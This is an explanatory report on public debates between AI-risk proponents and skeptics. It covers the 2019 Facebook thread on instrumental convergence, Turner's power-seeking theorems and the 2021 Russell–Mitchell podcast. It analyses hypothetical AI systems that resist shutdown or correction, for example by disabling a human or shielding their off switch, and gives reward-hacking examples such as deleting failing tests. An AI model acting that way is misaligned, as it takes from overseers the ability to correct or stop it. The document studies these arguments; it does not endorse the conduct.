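# Public debates between AI risk proponents and skeptical machine learning researchers

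## Who the two sides are and how an exchange can be judged

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Philosophers and computer scientists have written about it for decades, mostly for one another. Since 2019 they have also argued about it publicly in a Facebook thread, on a podcast, before a paying audience at the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, in newspapers, on social media, and in replies to a long 2025 essay called "AI as Normal Technology". Risk proponents think the danger is serious enough to act on now. Risk skeptics think it is negligible, remote or easily managed, though several of these skeptics worry a good deal about other harms from AI.

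Both sides include people who know the technology well. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the neural-network method behind current AI systems. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, describes LeCun as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about the risks.

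### The terms

Humanity could recover from a terrible accident but not from an existential catastrophe, which would either kill everyone or leave the survivors permanently unable to decide what happens to them. Hinton has warned of both. He expects a "Chernobyl" of AI in 2026 or 2027, perhaps a temporary failure of financial or power systems, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, a Romanian account of his interview with *The Guardian*. On the BBC in September 2026, he also spoke of AI systems developing a lethal virus, according to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Such a virus would be an existential catastrophe if it killed everyone.

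Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. The same system could, for example, prepare a company's tax return and plan a chemistry experiment. The debaters define AGI differently, and some doubt that the term is very useful. A superintelligence would far exceed humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including research, planning and persuasion, as chess programs already do at chess. Recent news uses the term more loosely because the Trump administration has adopted "Super Intelligence" as a new name for AI, according to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*.

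Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Suppose a programmer asks a system to get rid of failing tests, meaning that it should fix the bugs, and the system deletes the tests. It has followed the literal instruction but not done what the programmer intended. Here that only annoys the programmer, but proponents fear the same failure in a system that nobody can correct afterwards.

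Two further claims explain why they expect the gap to be dangerous. One is instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to run a shipping network would both get more done with more computing power, and neither would get anything done after being switched off. Both therefore have a reason to acquire computers and to stay on, though nobody instructed them to do either. Hinton makes this point in terms of subgoals. NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) reports his September 2026 warning that, even with no bad actor involved, an AI system could derive subgoals that lead it to want to get rid of people.

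Orthogonality is the claim that high intelligence can go together with almost any goal. Gazzetta's *«Ο νονός της AI» προειδοποιεί* reports that Hinton made the same point in Toronto, saying that a system can be extremely intelligent without sharing human goals. For example, if a programmer reverses the sign of the score a chess program tries to maximise, the same search that found the best moves will find the worst ones just as skilfully. This example proves less than it may seem to, because a chess program keeps its goal in a separate piece of code that a programmer can edit, and a large neural network trained on human writing has no such piece. Orthogonality implies that a highly intelligent machine with alien goals is possible, but it doesn't establish how likely training is to produce one, and debaters often move from the claim that such a machine is possible to the claim that it is likely.

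Proponents argue, roughly, that companies may build superintelligent systems, that nobody yet knows how to align these systems reliably, and that intelligence alone will not give them the right goals. They say most wrong goals would give such a system reason to gain resources and avoid correction, and that by then people could not stop it. Skeptics differ on which step they reject.

### The proponents

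Hinton spent much of his career at the University of Toronto, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction in the coming decades at 10 to 20 per cent. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, complained in September 2026 that the number had no basis in science or research. Hinton replied, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) on the Phoenix site (凤凰网), that he was not making a prediction. He said he wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10 per cent chance of rolling over. He had already told the BBC that 10 per cent seemed a reasonable guess and 1 per cent a silly one, and that nobody knows how to make the estimate. His figure is therefore better read as a warning than as a measurement.

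His estimate of when the danger will arrive has also shortened, from 30–50 years to 10–20 and then, by September 2026, to perhaps ten or fewer, 凤凰网 reported. Even so, he told *The Guardian* that he does not see himself as a doomer and that AI could lead to great things. He wants companies to have to show an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration that a model does more good than harm before they release it.

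Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. According to LawZero's page *Yoshua Bengio*, he decided in 2023 to devote the rest of his career to reducing catastrophic AI risks. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit, in 2025 to develop what he calls Scientist AI, a system that estimates what is true and has no goals of its own. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, an assessment with more than 100 contributors, and the World Economic Forum lists him as co-chair of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. He has spoken more sharply in 2026. His website carries a speech to the UN Security Council and an article that urges people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies.

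Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote with Peter Norvig the textbook that a large share of AI students have learned from. He worries about a standard assumption in the field, that engineers give a machine a fixed objective, which it then optimises. He would rather build machines that remain unsure what people want and so have a reason to let people correct them. He has compared the risk from superintelligent AI to nuclear war. Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which in March 2023 published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

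Eliezer Yudkowsky holds the most extreme position. He has no university post but co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he has argued for more than twenty years that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. He wants a worldwide halt to its development. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in 2024, and then led the writing of *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and humans lose control of its progress. He joins these debates mainly as a forecaster and, unlike most of the others, has put dates on his claims.

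These six disagree about policy. Yudkowsky regards a drug-style approval agency as hopelessly inadequate, and Bengio is building the sort of advanced system that Yudkowsky would rather nobody built. They also don't speak for the AI companies, although some company heads voice the same fear. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both warn of catastrophe while building the technology. Hinton says that Altman understands the risks but puts money first.

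### The skeptics

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025 and is a professor at New York University, according to Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun*. He now chairs AMI Labs, a company that aims to build "world models", which Fortune (2025) describes as systems that understand physics, have lasting memory and plan complex actions, whereas today's chatbots predict the next word. He expects AI to reach the human level step by step, and he thinks engineers can keep it under control with what he calls objective-driven AI, a system that plans its actions to satisfy explicit goals within built-in safety limits. He responds to the instrumental convergence argument by saying that the urge to dominate comes from biology, not from intelligence.

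Gradual progress matters to LeCun's case. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 박 (2026) reports that he told a meeting in Seoul that present AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that an all-powerful system cannot appear suddenly because AI evolves little by little across many fields. Such gradual progress would give engineers warnings and time to act on them. Without it, the comparison he often makes with jet aircraft, which became safe through long experience of failure, would lose much of its force.

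Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who has long studied how far machines fall short of humans at abstraction and analogy, rejects an earlier step in the argument. In 2023 she thought that human-level AI was far off and that talk of extinction distracted from existing harms such as disinformation. She and LeCun argued on the same team at the Munk Debate, though a listener could reasonably find that their speeches did not quite fit together. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, appears only in the 2019 exchange, where he and LeCun argued that evolution gave animals their drive to survive and that machines have no such history.

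Andrew Ng co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, and the online-course company Coursera. Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* quotes him in its title from a September 2026 television interview. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, adds that he told a US Senate forum the same in 2023. Much of his case is about companies' motives. He says they talk up the danger because it brings publicity, impresses investors, and may persuade governments to pass rules that keep out free competing models. That may well be true of some companies, but it applies much less to Hinton, who left his company in order to speak, or to Bengio, who runs a nonprofit, and a claim made for money can still be correct. Ng's other argument responds to the proponents more directly.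 He says nobody controls an aeroplane perfectly, yet engineers made flying safe by finding faults and fixing them, and AI is now going through the same process.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, who is finishing a doctorate there before joining the Berkeley faculty in 2027, wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* and then "AI as Normal Technology". They emphasize diffusion, the spread of a technology into use by firms, institutions and people, which they expect to be slow however quickly the inventions come. In their list of essays, they also say that no threshold of capability will bring sudden impacts and that estimates of the probability of existential risk are too unreliable to inform policy. Hinton's view of how well anyone can estimate that probability is closer to theirs than headlines suggest.

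Because the skeptics have different reasons, the same evidence can weaken one skeptic's case without affecting another's. Rapid progress towards human-level AI counts against what Mitchell thought in 2023, but not against LeCun's claim that people will control the result. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept every new benchmark score and still expect slow effects. The proponents differ in the same way. A few years of slow progress would count against Kokotajlo's scenario but wouldn't affect Russell's argument about fixed objectives.

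### Five tests for an exchange

Who won a debate depends mostly on the audience. Whether the argument made progress is a separate question, which five tests help to answer. The tests are this report's own, and none of the debaters proposed or agreed to them.

1. Each side restates the other's claim in words that the other side would accept.
2. The main argument gets an answer.
3. Somebody names a crux, a claim on which the disagreement turns, so that settling it would change at least one side's conclusion.
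4. Somebody concedes a point or changes a view that he or she had stated before.
5. Later work comes of it, such as an experiment, a paper or a joint statement that takes up the disputed question.

The opponent judges the first test, because only the person whose view is being summarized can confirm that the summary is accurate. A summary that makes the audience laugh may still be accurate. An answer can pass the second test without being right, as long as it denies a premise or shows that the conclusion does not follow. A remark about the speaker's motives therefore fails, and so does a good reply to a weaker argument that the other side also made.

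A crux should be something that a person could in principle check. Suppose a skeptic says, "I would start to worry if a system with an ordinary task hid from its operators in order to keep running, and nobody had told it to." Researchers can look for that behavior, but a statement like "I would worry if AI became dangerous" is too vague to check.

The last two tests depend on whether the exchange caused the change of mind or the later work. Researchers in this field change their minds for many reasons, and one who grows alarmed after using a new model has not conceded anything to the person she debated the year before. Her change of mind matters to the wider dispute but counts for little in judging the exchange. Later work counts only if it refers to the exchange or clearly takes up a question the exchange left open.

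Both sides can still be wrong after an exchange that passes all five tests, and an exchange that fails most of them can be useful to a listener new to the arguments. The third test deserves the most weight, since people can courteously restate each other's views without learning what would change anybody's mind.

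## The 2019 thread on whether a machine would resist being switched off

On 26 September 2019, Zador and LeCun, who then worked for Facebook (now Meta), published a short article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, on Scientific American's blog network. They argued that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They defined intelligence as the ability to gain knowledge and skills and use them in pursuit of a goal, which has to come from somewhere else. In their view, natural selection gave animals their goals by favouring those that fought to survive. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct and can serve whatever goals people set.

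Zador and LeCun drew their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, and orangutans live mostly alone. The males of both species do fight over mates, so they concluded that dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. They expected armies to turn AI into weapons and employers to replace workers with it, and they thought worry about robot takeovers distracted people from these dangers.

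Evolution gave animals a survival instinct, but the argument doesn't show that only evolution can produce something that behaves like one. Flight also evolved in birds, and people have built aircraft that fly.

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and the debate took place in the comments. A copy survives on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A commenter named Elliot Olds objected that a capable AI given the goal of making as much money as possible on the stock market will resist shutdown, because shutdown would stop it making money. He told LeCun he had never seen him address this point directly.

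Russell then gave an example that people still quote. It was a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a choice that specifies the possible situations, the actions available in each, the odds of what happens next, and the rewards. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, even though nobody has given it hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct. Russell added that nobody could address this point, because it was a simple mathematical observation.

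### LeCun's five replies

Bengio asked LeCun what he made of that. LeCun restated the argument accurately enough (a dead robot can't fetch coffee, so self-preservation becomes a subgoal) and gave five replies:

1. Once the robot has brought the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself, and its owner can turn it off.
2. Only an "unbelievably stupid" designer would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms.
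3. Only an incompetent one would leave out a way to add new terms when the machine misbehaves, as education and laws do for people.
4. Physics limits every machine, and a large machine with many needs is open to attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
5. A second machine built only to neutralize the first will win every time if it has similar computing resources, because specialized machines beat general ones.

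LeCun was also annoyed, and said that Russell had called him stupid in *Vanity Fair*. The passage he pasted in doesn't contain the word, but in it Russell says that LeCun's view is "simply and mathematically false" and that people had explained this to him in very simple terms. LeCun answered that he understood the argument perfectly well. He thought it mattered only in a fantasy world whose engineers were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them moronic objectives with no safeguards. He said that cars without brakes would kill people too, but that no one would have a reason to leave out the brakes.

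The replies are of uneven quality. The trouble in Russell's example comes before the robot delivers the cup, so it doesn't help that the robot loses its reason to stay on afterward. Olds's trading program never finishes its task. The appeals to physical attack and to a guardian machine concern who would win a fight, which is worth knowing, but by then the first machine has already resisted. It's also doubtful that a specialist always wins. A chess program beats a general-purpose chatbot at chess because the rules are fixed, whereas an opponent in a fight may be able to change its methods.

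That leaves the safeguard terms and the means of adding more of them, and most of LeCun's case rests on these.

### The coffee example in numbers

Nobody in the thread put numbers on the coffee example, but they help show which claims were right. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't, and let *p* be the chance that the human switches it off first. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it presses the button that disables the human, and the button always works and pressing it doesn't reduce the reward, its expected reward is 1. Disabling the human therefore raises the expected reward by *p*. When *p* is 0.01 the gain is tiny, but nothing in the objective offsets it, so the best plan still includes disabling the human. Russell was right about his example, and he claimed no more than this about it.

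A safeguard of the kind LeCun had in mind would impose a penalty *c* for disabling a human. Pressing the button would then bring the robot 1 − *c*, so it would do better to leave the human alone whenever *c* is larger than *p*, the chance of being switched off. If *c* is 0.05 and the chance of switch-off is 1 per cent, the robot expects 0.99 if it leaves the human alone and 0.95 if it presses the button. The safeguard works in this case, and LeCun was right that a simple term in the objective can remove the incentive to disable the human. But if the chance of switch-off is 10 per cent, leaving the human alone brings only 0.90, so the robot presses the button despite the penalty.

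Zador raised a different objection, questioning whether switching off the human is the best plan. He argued that unless the robot is omnipotent, people might retaliate, or might have built protector robots at least as well armed as the coffee robot. Let *r* be the chance that somebody destroys the robot before it delivers the coffee, in revenge for what it did to the human. Disabling the human then yields 1 − *r* − *c*, and is worthwhile only if *p* is greater than *r* + *c*.

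| Chance of switch-off (*p*) | Penalty (*c*) | Chance of retaliation (*r*) | Expected reward if the robot leaves the human alone | Expected reward if it disables the human | Better plan for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | Disable |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.95 | Leave alone |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Disable |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.87 | Leave alone |
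| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.93 | Disable |

The last two rows show the problem with relying on retaliation, which restrains the robot only as long as people can hit back. Unlike a penalty in the objective, *r* therefore shrinks as the machine grows more capable, and Russell is worried about highly capable machines.

Making the penalty very large works in the toy example, where any penalty above 1 is enough because *p* can't exceed 1. Choosing a penalty for a real robot is harder. Suppose a walk across the office carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of scalding someone, and the designer has set the penalty for harming a human at 1,000. The expected penalty for the walk is then 1, which cancels the whole reward for the coffee, so the robot has no reason to leave the kitchen. A penalty can be too large as well as too small, and the right size depends on odds that the designer may not know.

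A penalty also covers only the acts that somebody thought to list. Zador wrote that an omnipotent robot would not need to kill anyone because it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He meant this as reassurance, and he concluded that killing all humans is the best plan in a set of scenarios "close to a set of measure 0", meaning almost never. But nobody could switch off a robot protected in this way. Suppose putting up the barrier reduces the robot's reward by 0.001. Its expected reward is then 0.999, against 0.99 for doing nothing at *p* = 0.01, and a penalty of 1,000 for harming humans makes no difference, since the barrier harms no one. Russell replied that a robot able to prevent anyone from ever switching it off was one of the things he was trying to avoid.

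Russell replied to the rest of Zador's comment with sarcasm, asking whether 2 + 2 no longer equals 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Zador answered that 642 and −638 also add up to 4, but are hardly the natural answer when someone asks for two numbers that do. Russell was talking about a problem he had defined, in which the button was the only way to stop the human, while Zador was talking about the real world, where a robot has many options and killing may well be a poor one. That was a fair point, but by then Zador had conceded the claim in the article's subtitle, that machines without a history of evolution have no drive to survive.

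### Would anyone leave the brakes out?

Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, sided with LeCun on this. She wrote that it would be odd to build a machine that can kill people and fetch coffee without also teaching it that coffee isn't worth a life. She granted that giving machines the right values was still a research challenge, but she was more optimistic than Russell about meeting it. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute answered that there are too many caveats to write them all into an objective, and that people have strong commercial reasons to sell AI before they get it right.

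Russell went further, saying that people build machines with the wrong objective all the time because they follow the field's standard assumption of a fixed objective. His examples were social media software that maximizes clicks and photo-labelling software that minimizes the total number of errors. Minimizing the total treats every error as equally bad, but in 2015 a Black software developer, Jacky Alciné, found that Google's photo service had labelled him and a friend as gorillas.

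LeCun then offered his employer, Facebook, as a counterexample. He wrote that people need a mechanism for changing objectives quickly, and that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell replied that this supported his own argument, because Facebook had stopped after its capable engineers chose the wrong objective. He added that its software was not very smart but was very powerful, since it dealt with billions of people for hours every day. LeCun saw nothing unusual in this, since bad side effects had appeared and the company had taken measures.

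Each of them was right about the part of the Facebook case that supported his own view. LeCun had argued that only stupid or incompetent people would leave the necessary terms out of an objective, but Facebook's engineers were neither, and they left them out. He had also argued that people can correct an objective afterwards, and at Facebook they did. But software that ranks posts has no model of the engineers who might edit it and no way to stop them, so the case can't show whether correction would still work on a machine that had both.

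LeCun wrote that "existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such." Russell asked who had designed climate change. He said that people created corporations to make profits, and that fossil-fuel companies foresaw global warming five decades earlier and outwitted the rest of humanity to keep selling. LeCun never answered this example directly. Earlier in the thread, he had said that societies correct the goals of corporations and governments through laws, and that the occasional failures to do so are a more immediate existential threat than AI. This made Russell's example hard for him to answer, because nobody designed those failures as threats.

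LeCun also doubted that the argument was worth having yet. He said that until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous, intelligent machine, they were arguing about the sex of angels. Russell thought this very weak, because his objection applied to any system that optimizes a fixed objective, and people could see that such a system would cause trouble without knowing how future systems would get better at optimizing. LeCun replied that hardly any AI systems in 2019 were autonomous. Engineers trained them in advance, and the systems then carried out their task without reference to the objective.

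### Bengio's summaries and LeCun's list

Bengio wrote out what each side had said, in order, which rarely happens in these debates. He included an argument that Russell had only hinted at by joking that the US National Rifle Association would approve of Zador's protector robots. Bengio took the joke to mean that the robots would carry weapons and might themselves have the wrong objectives. Zador agreed with much of the summary and added that giving machines the right values is an important problem that nobody has solved. LeCun asked for a correction, saying that his guardian machines would be more like police than soldiers and would have jurisdiction only over AI systems.

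Bengio guessed that part of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent probability of fixing the problem, while Russell might not. This was a shrewd suggestion, because a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone alive in 2019 amounts to an expected 7 or 8 million deaths, and no regulator would license a power station with that risk. Neither side responded to the figure, so it remained unclear whether they agreed on the odds. Bengio also warned that one greedy or foolish person might release a harmful AI on purpose, a danger the others had hardly mentioned and discussed little in reply.

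His main technical worry was that a sufficiently clever system might foil people's attempts to set its objective. LeCun answered that people could then build equally powerful systems to set objectives, as in a generative adversarial network. There, one program produces fake images, for example, while another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves against the other. Bengio, who had helped invent the method, pointed out that discriminators tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a fixed one ends up producing a single kind of output. In other words, a strong optimizer finds the weak spot in whatever evaluates it. Bengio didn't think this was fatal, but he said more research was needed, and he liked Russell's idea of machines that stay unsure what people want.

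Near the end, LeCun listed points on which the participants might agree. He said that because people can't predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, objectives must be open to change, and people must change them whenever bad effects appear. Smaller adjustments should also be easy to train into a machine through simple interaction, much as parents educate a child. He suggested that they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally producing systems powerful enough to threaten humanity, with objectives that were badly designed and "(somehow) un-modifiable".

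This was the most useful comment in the thread because it identified a crux of the disagreement. The word "somehow" also shows that LeCun had not understood the mechanism, which the coffee example explains. If the human is on the way to change the robot's objective from coffee to tea, rather than to switch it off, a robot rewarded only for coffee loses just as much, so it still gains *p* by preventing the change. Such a machine therefore has reason to disable the means of correction that LeCun relied on, unless the designers find an objective that makes it indifferent to correction or favorable to it. Nobody made this argument to him directly. Bengio came closest in his last reply, where he wrote that as systems grow more powerful, they can exploit flaws in their objectives more easily and each flaw does more harm, which leaves people little time or warning to react.

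### Turner's verdict and his theorem

Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, read the thread with some frustration because he had spent the summer of 2019 trying to prove mathematically that instrumental convergence is real, and he hadn't finished. Reviewing the thread more than a year later, he called the debate "really, really confused" and said he didn't think people had significantly changed their minds. He thought the participants should have specified an environment, stated their beliefs about the agent's objective, and debated how probable it was that seeking power would be the best plan.

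He was right that nobody gave up a main position. The charge of confusion seems a little harsh, because LeCun clearly stated the remaining disagreement, but the participants did switch between discussing what a machine could do, what would be best for it to do, and what it probably would do.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites both the article and the thread. It aims to clarify whether power-seeking follows from intelligence or whether people only imagine it by picturing machines as human. Turner and colleagues presented the work in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

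In a small example, an agent can go left to a single final outcome or right to a choice of three, and it cares only about where it ends up. If any four different rewards, say 10, 7, 4 and 1, are assigned to the outcomes at random, there are 24 possible arrangements. The 10 is on the left in 6 of them and on the right in the other 18, so going right is best in three quarters of cases, though nothing in the set-up refers to power or survival. If the outcome on the left is shutdown, the agent avoids shutdown in those same cases. With 999 outcomes on the right, it does so 99.9 per cent of the time.

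The general theorem uses the same reshuffling. Turner and colleagues take any reward function, meaning any assignment of rewards to situations, and consider every way of rearranging its values. They count an action as best for "most" reward functions if it comes out ahead in at least as many of the reshuffled versions as it comes out behind. They then prove that when one set of final outcomes contains a copy of another, the larger set comes out ahead at least as often as the smaller one. If the larger set also contains worthwhile extra outcomes, it comes out ahead more often for at least some reward functions. A shutdown state leads nowhere else, so an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will tend to avoid it. In their Pac-Man example, for most ways of scoring the game, including ones unlike the real score, the best player avoids being eaten by a ghost right away, because a living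 player can still reach thousands of outcomes and a dead one is stuck at "game over".

They define power as the average reward an agent could achieve from a given position across many possible goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one place can expect ½, while an agent free to settle in the better of two places can expect ⅔. The result is not true by definition, because in one of their examples the position with more options lies on a detour, and going there is best for only a third of the reward functions.

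The theorem refutes the article's claim that a machine needs something like an evolved instinct before it will act to survive, because the incentive comes from the structure of the environment. It doesn't refute LeCun's reply, since designers don't assign rewards at random. An engineer who wants a machine to accept shutdown can deliberately put the 10 on the left. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, and say only that it may be hard to find one that avoids bad power-seeking. The theorem should worry people a great deal if designers' mistakes are like reshuffling the rewards, but not if they only lower a 10 to a 9. The mathematics can't be used to predict which kind of mistake designers will make.

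Turner and colleagues also warn that their paper covers small idealized worlds in which the agent can see everything and always chooses the best possible plan, whereas real tasks hide information and learned behaviour is rarely optimal. They say they haven't proved that superintelligent systems will seek power, or shown when a power-seeking agent would take power away from others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a similarly modest conclusion, that the idea of power as a convergent goal contains an element of truth but may be of limited use for prediction, except for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

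Turner now regards his original paper as misleading because it treats the reward as the goal that the trained system will have. In training, he argues, the reward controls how strongly each experience changes the network, and the network needn't end up pursuing the reward at all. A coffee robot trained in a building where nobody ever touched its switch may have learned to carry cups to desks without learning anything about switches, even though disabling the human would be the optimal policy. LeCun made a similar point in 2019, when he remarked that trained systems carry out their tasks with no regard to the objective.

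The caveat doesn't bring back the argument from evolution, since a trained system may learn to resist shutdown without being anywhere near optimal. Turner's 2022 sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drops the assumption of optimality and relies on a weaker property, that changing a system's target changes where it goes. A car's navigation system has this property. Most addresses a driver can enter are outside the garage, so most of them take the car out of it, even if the routes are bad. Researchers only later ran the experiments needed to test whether training gives AI systems goals that work like this.

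### Better defences of LeCun's position

LeCun could have made a stronger case for his claim that no competent person would omit the safeguards. A month after the thread, *Fetch The Coffee!* (2019) pointed out that Russell's example mixes two different robots. One is an appliance much like a vacuum cleaner. Its programmers have hard-coded everything it knows about coffee, and it is about as dangerous as any other machinery. The other is a general servant that nobody has trained to fetch coffee, and that can also ask Sandra about the two o'clock meeting. To fetch the coffee, it must work out that the speaker wants real coffee rather than a photograph, and wants it now, unfrozen and in a cup. A machine that gets all of that right seems unlikely to get only the question about killing people wrong, so it might come with some of the safeguards already in place.

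Commenters replied that the general servant would still have an objective, perhaps something like satisfying requests, and that a flaw in this objective would matter far more than a misunderstanding about coffee. The servant might come to prefer people whose requests were easy to satisfy. One commenter compared LeCun to a man who has proof that typing random characters into a certain computer will probably make it explode, but who says he never types random characters and carries on with his work. Someone else replied that LeCun probably thinks nearly all inputs are harmless and only a small range of stupid ones cause the explosion. This exchange sums up the disagreement, which is over the same question about designers' mistakes that Turner's theorem leaves open.

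*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) is the most careful reply to the proponents. It separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help an agent achieve many different goals, that many agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control. The argument for existential risk depends on the third, which is the strongest. Thorstad writes that he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. These concerns play the same role as the penalty *c* in the coffee example. He thinks proponents need to give an argument that artificial agents will lack such concerns, and that Turner's theorem doesn't provide one.

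Thorstad accepts that designers specify rewards badly. Researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head. Others wanted a system to stack a red brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick, but it stood the red brick on end instead. But he notes that these systems were simple and doubts that such mistakes lead to indifference to human survival. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

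That test would have pleased LeCun, and it is evidence against the idea that a machine would be too literal-minded to see what is wrong with killing someone to get coffee. It is weaker evidence about what a machine would do. In Russell's example, the robot may know that the human objects, but it presses the button anyway because its objective gives the objection no weight.

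## Russell and Mitchell in 2021 on whether an intelligent machine would know what people mean

About sixteen months after the Facebook thread, Russell debated the subject again, this time with Mitchell, in a 48-minute podcast episode, Munk Debates' *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks* (3 February 2021). Russell argued for the motion in the title, to which the organizers had added "of our time", and Mitchell argued against it.

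The Computing Community Consortium, a research body, reported that Mitchell, who sat on its council, said superintelligence is not a short-term existential risk because researchers are far from building it. She was more concerned about surveillance, racial and gender bias, and companies' use of AI systems that don't deserve trust. Russell said that AI needs a new foundation, and that nobody knows how long building one will take or how much time is left.

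Russell and Mitchell were closer on the timing of general-purpose AI than they sound. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) also denied that it was near, and he endorsed a 1977 guess that it would take between five and 500 years. But he didn't think that was a reason to wait. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he asks whether people who spotted an asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069 would wait until 2068 to start work. The more interesting disagreement was about what a superintelligent machine would be like.

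### The argument from common sense

Much of the debate concerned the word "intelligence", according to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a listener's essay on the episode. Mitchell's argument has three steps:

1. A generally intelligent machine has common sense.
2. Common sense includes grasping what an instruction is meant to achieve, even if the instruction is incomplete.
3. A machine that follows an instruction to disaster therefore isn't generally intelligent.

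Mitchell gave the example of a machine that burns up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task. She said that even people have more sense than that, so it would be a mistake to call the machine's intelligence superhuman.

Mitchell had already used this argument against *Human Compatible*. Russell had asked what would happen if a superintelligent climate system, given the job of returning carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, decided to reduce the human population to zero. In *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, Mitchell (2019) objected that such a machine is supposed to surpass every human in wisdom and social skills, yet lacks common sense. In her view, Russell had imagined a mind as flexible as a person's that somehow kept the "speed, precision and programmability of a computer".

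Mitchell bases her objection on research into embodied cognition, the idea that thinking depends on the body, perception and emotion. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), published two months after the podcast, she argues that people's desires, emotions, sense of self and understanding of the world are closely interconnected, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests a purely rational intelligence could exist without them. She had admitted in 2019 that she couldn't prove this.

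Even if the theory is right, the three steps don't show that people are safe. They only settle whether to call the machine intelligent, and an unintelligent machine that wrecks the world is just as much of a problem. Mitchell therefore also needs to claim that a machine without common sense could never become powerful enough to wreck the world. This is plausible, because a machine that can't tell what people mean would be bad at hiring contractors or deceiving inspectors, and would probably fail long before it gained control of the universe's energy.

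A harder problem is that understanding an instruction prevents a disaster only if the machine acts on what it understands. Mitchell's definition of common sense seems to cover both understanding and action, since it includes knowledge of the world and the ability to use it to make predictions and guide action. But a machine could use that knowledge to pursue any goal, and she and Russell disagree about the machine's goal.

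### Machines that are unsure what people want

Russell starts from his field's usual definition of machine intelligence, which is how well a machine's choices are likely to serve its goals. On the podcast he compared the result to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and so lost his food and family. The click-maximizing software he had cited in the Facebook thread has the same defect, because it gives no weight to anything its objective leaves out.

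Russell's alternative is a machine that stays unsure what people want. Its formal version is an assistance game, a mathematical model whose players are a human and a robot. The robot has to maximize the human's reward, which only the human knows. It starts with probabilities for what the human might want and revises them as it observes what the human does and says. A request for coffee is then evidence about what someone wants, and the robot has no reason to pursue coffee above all else.

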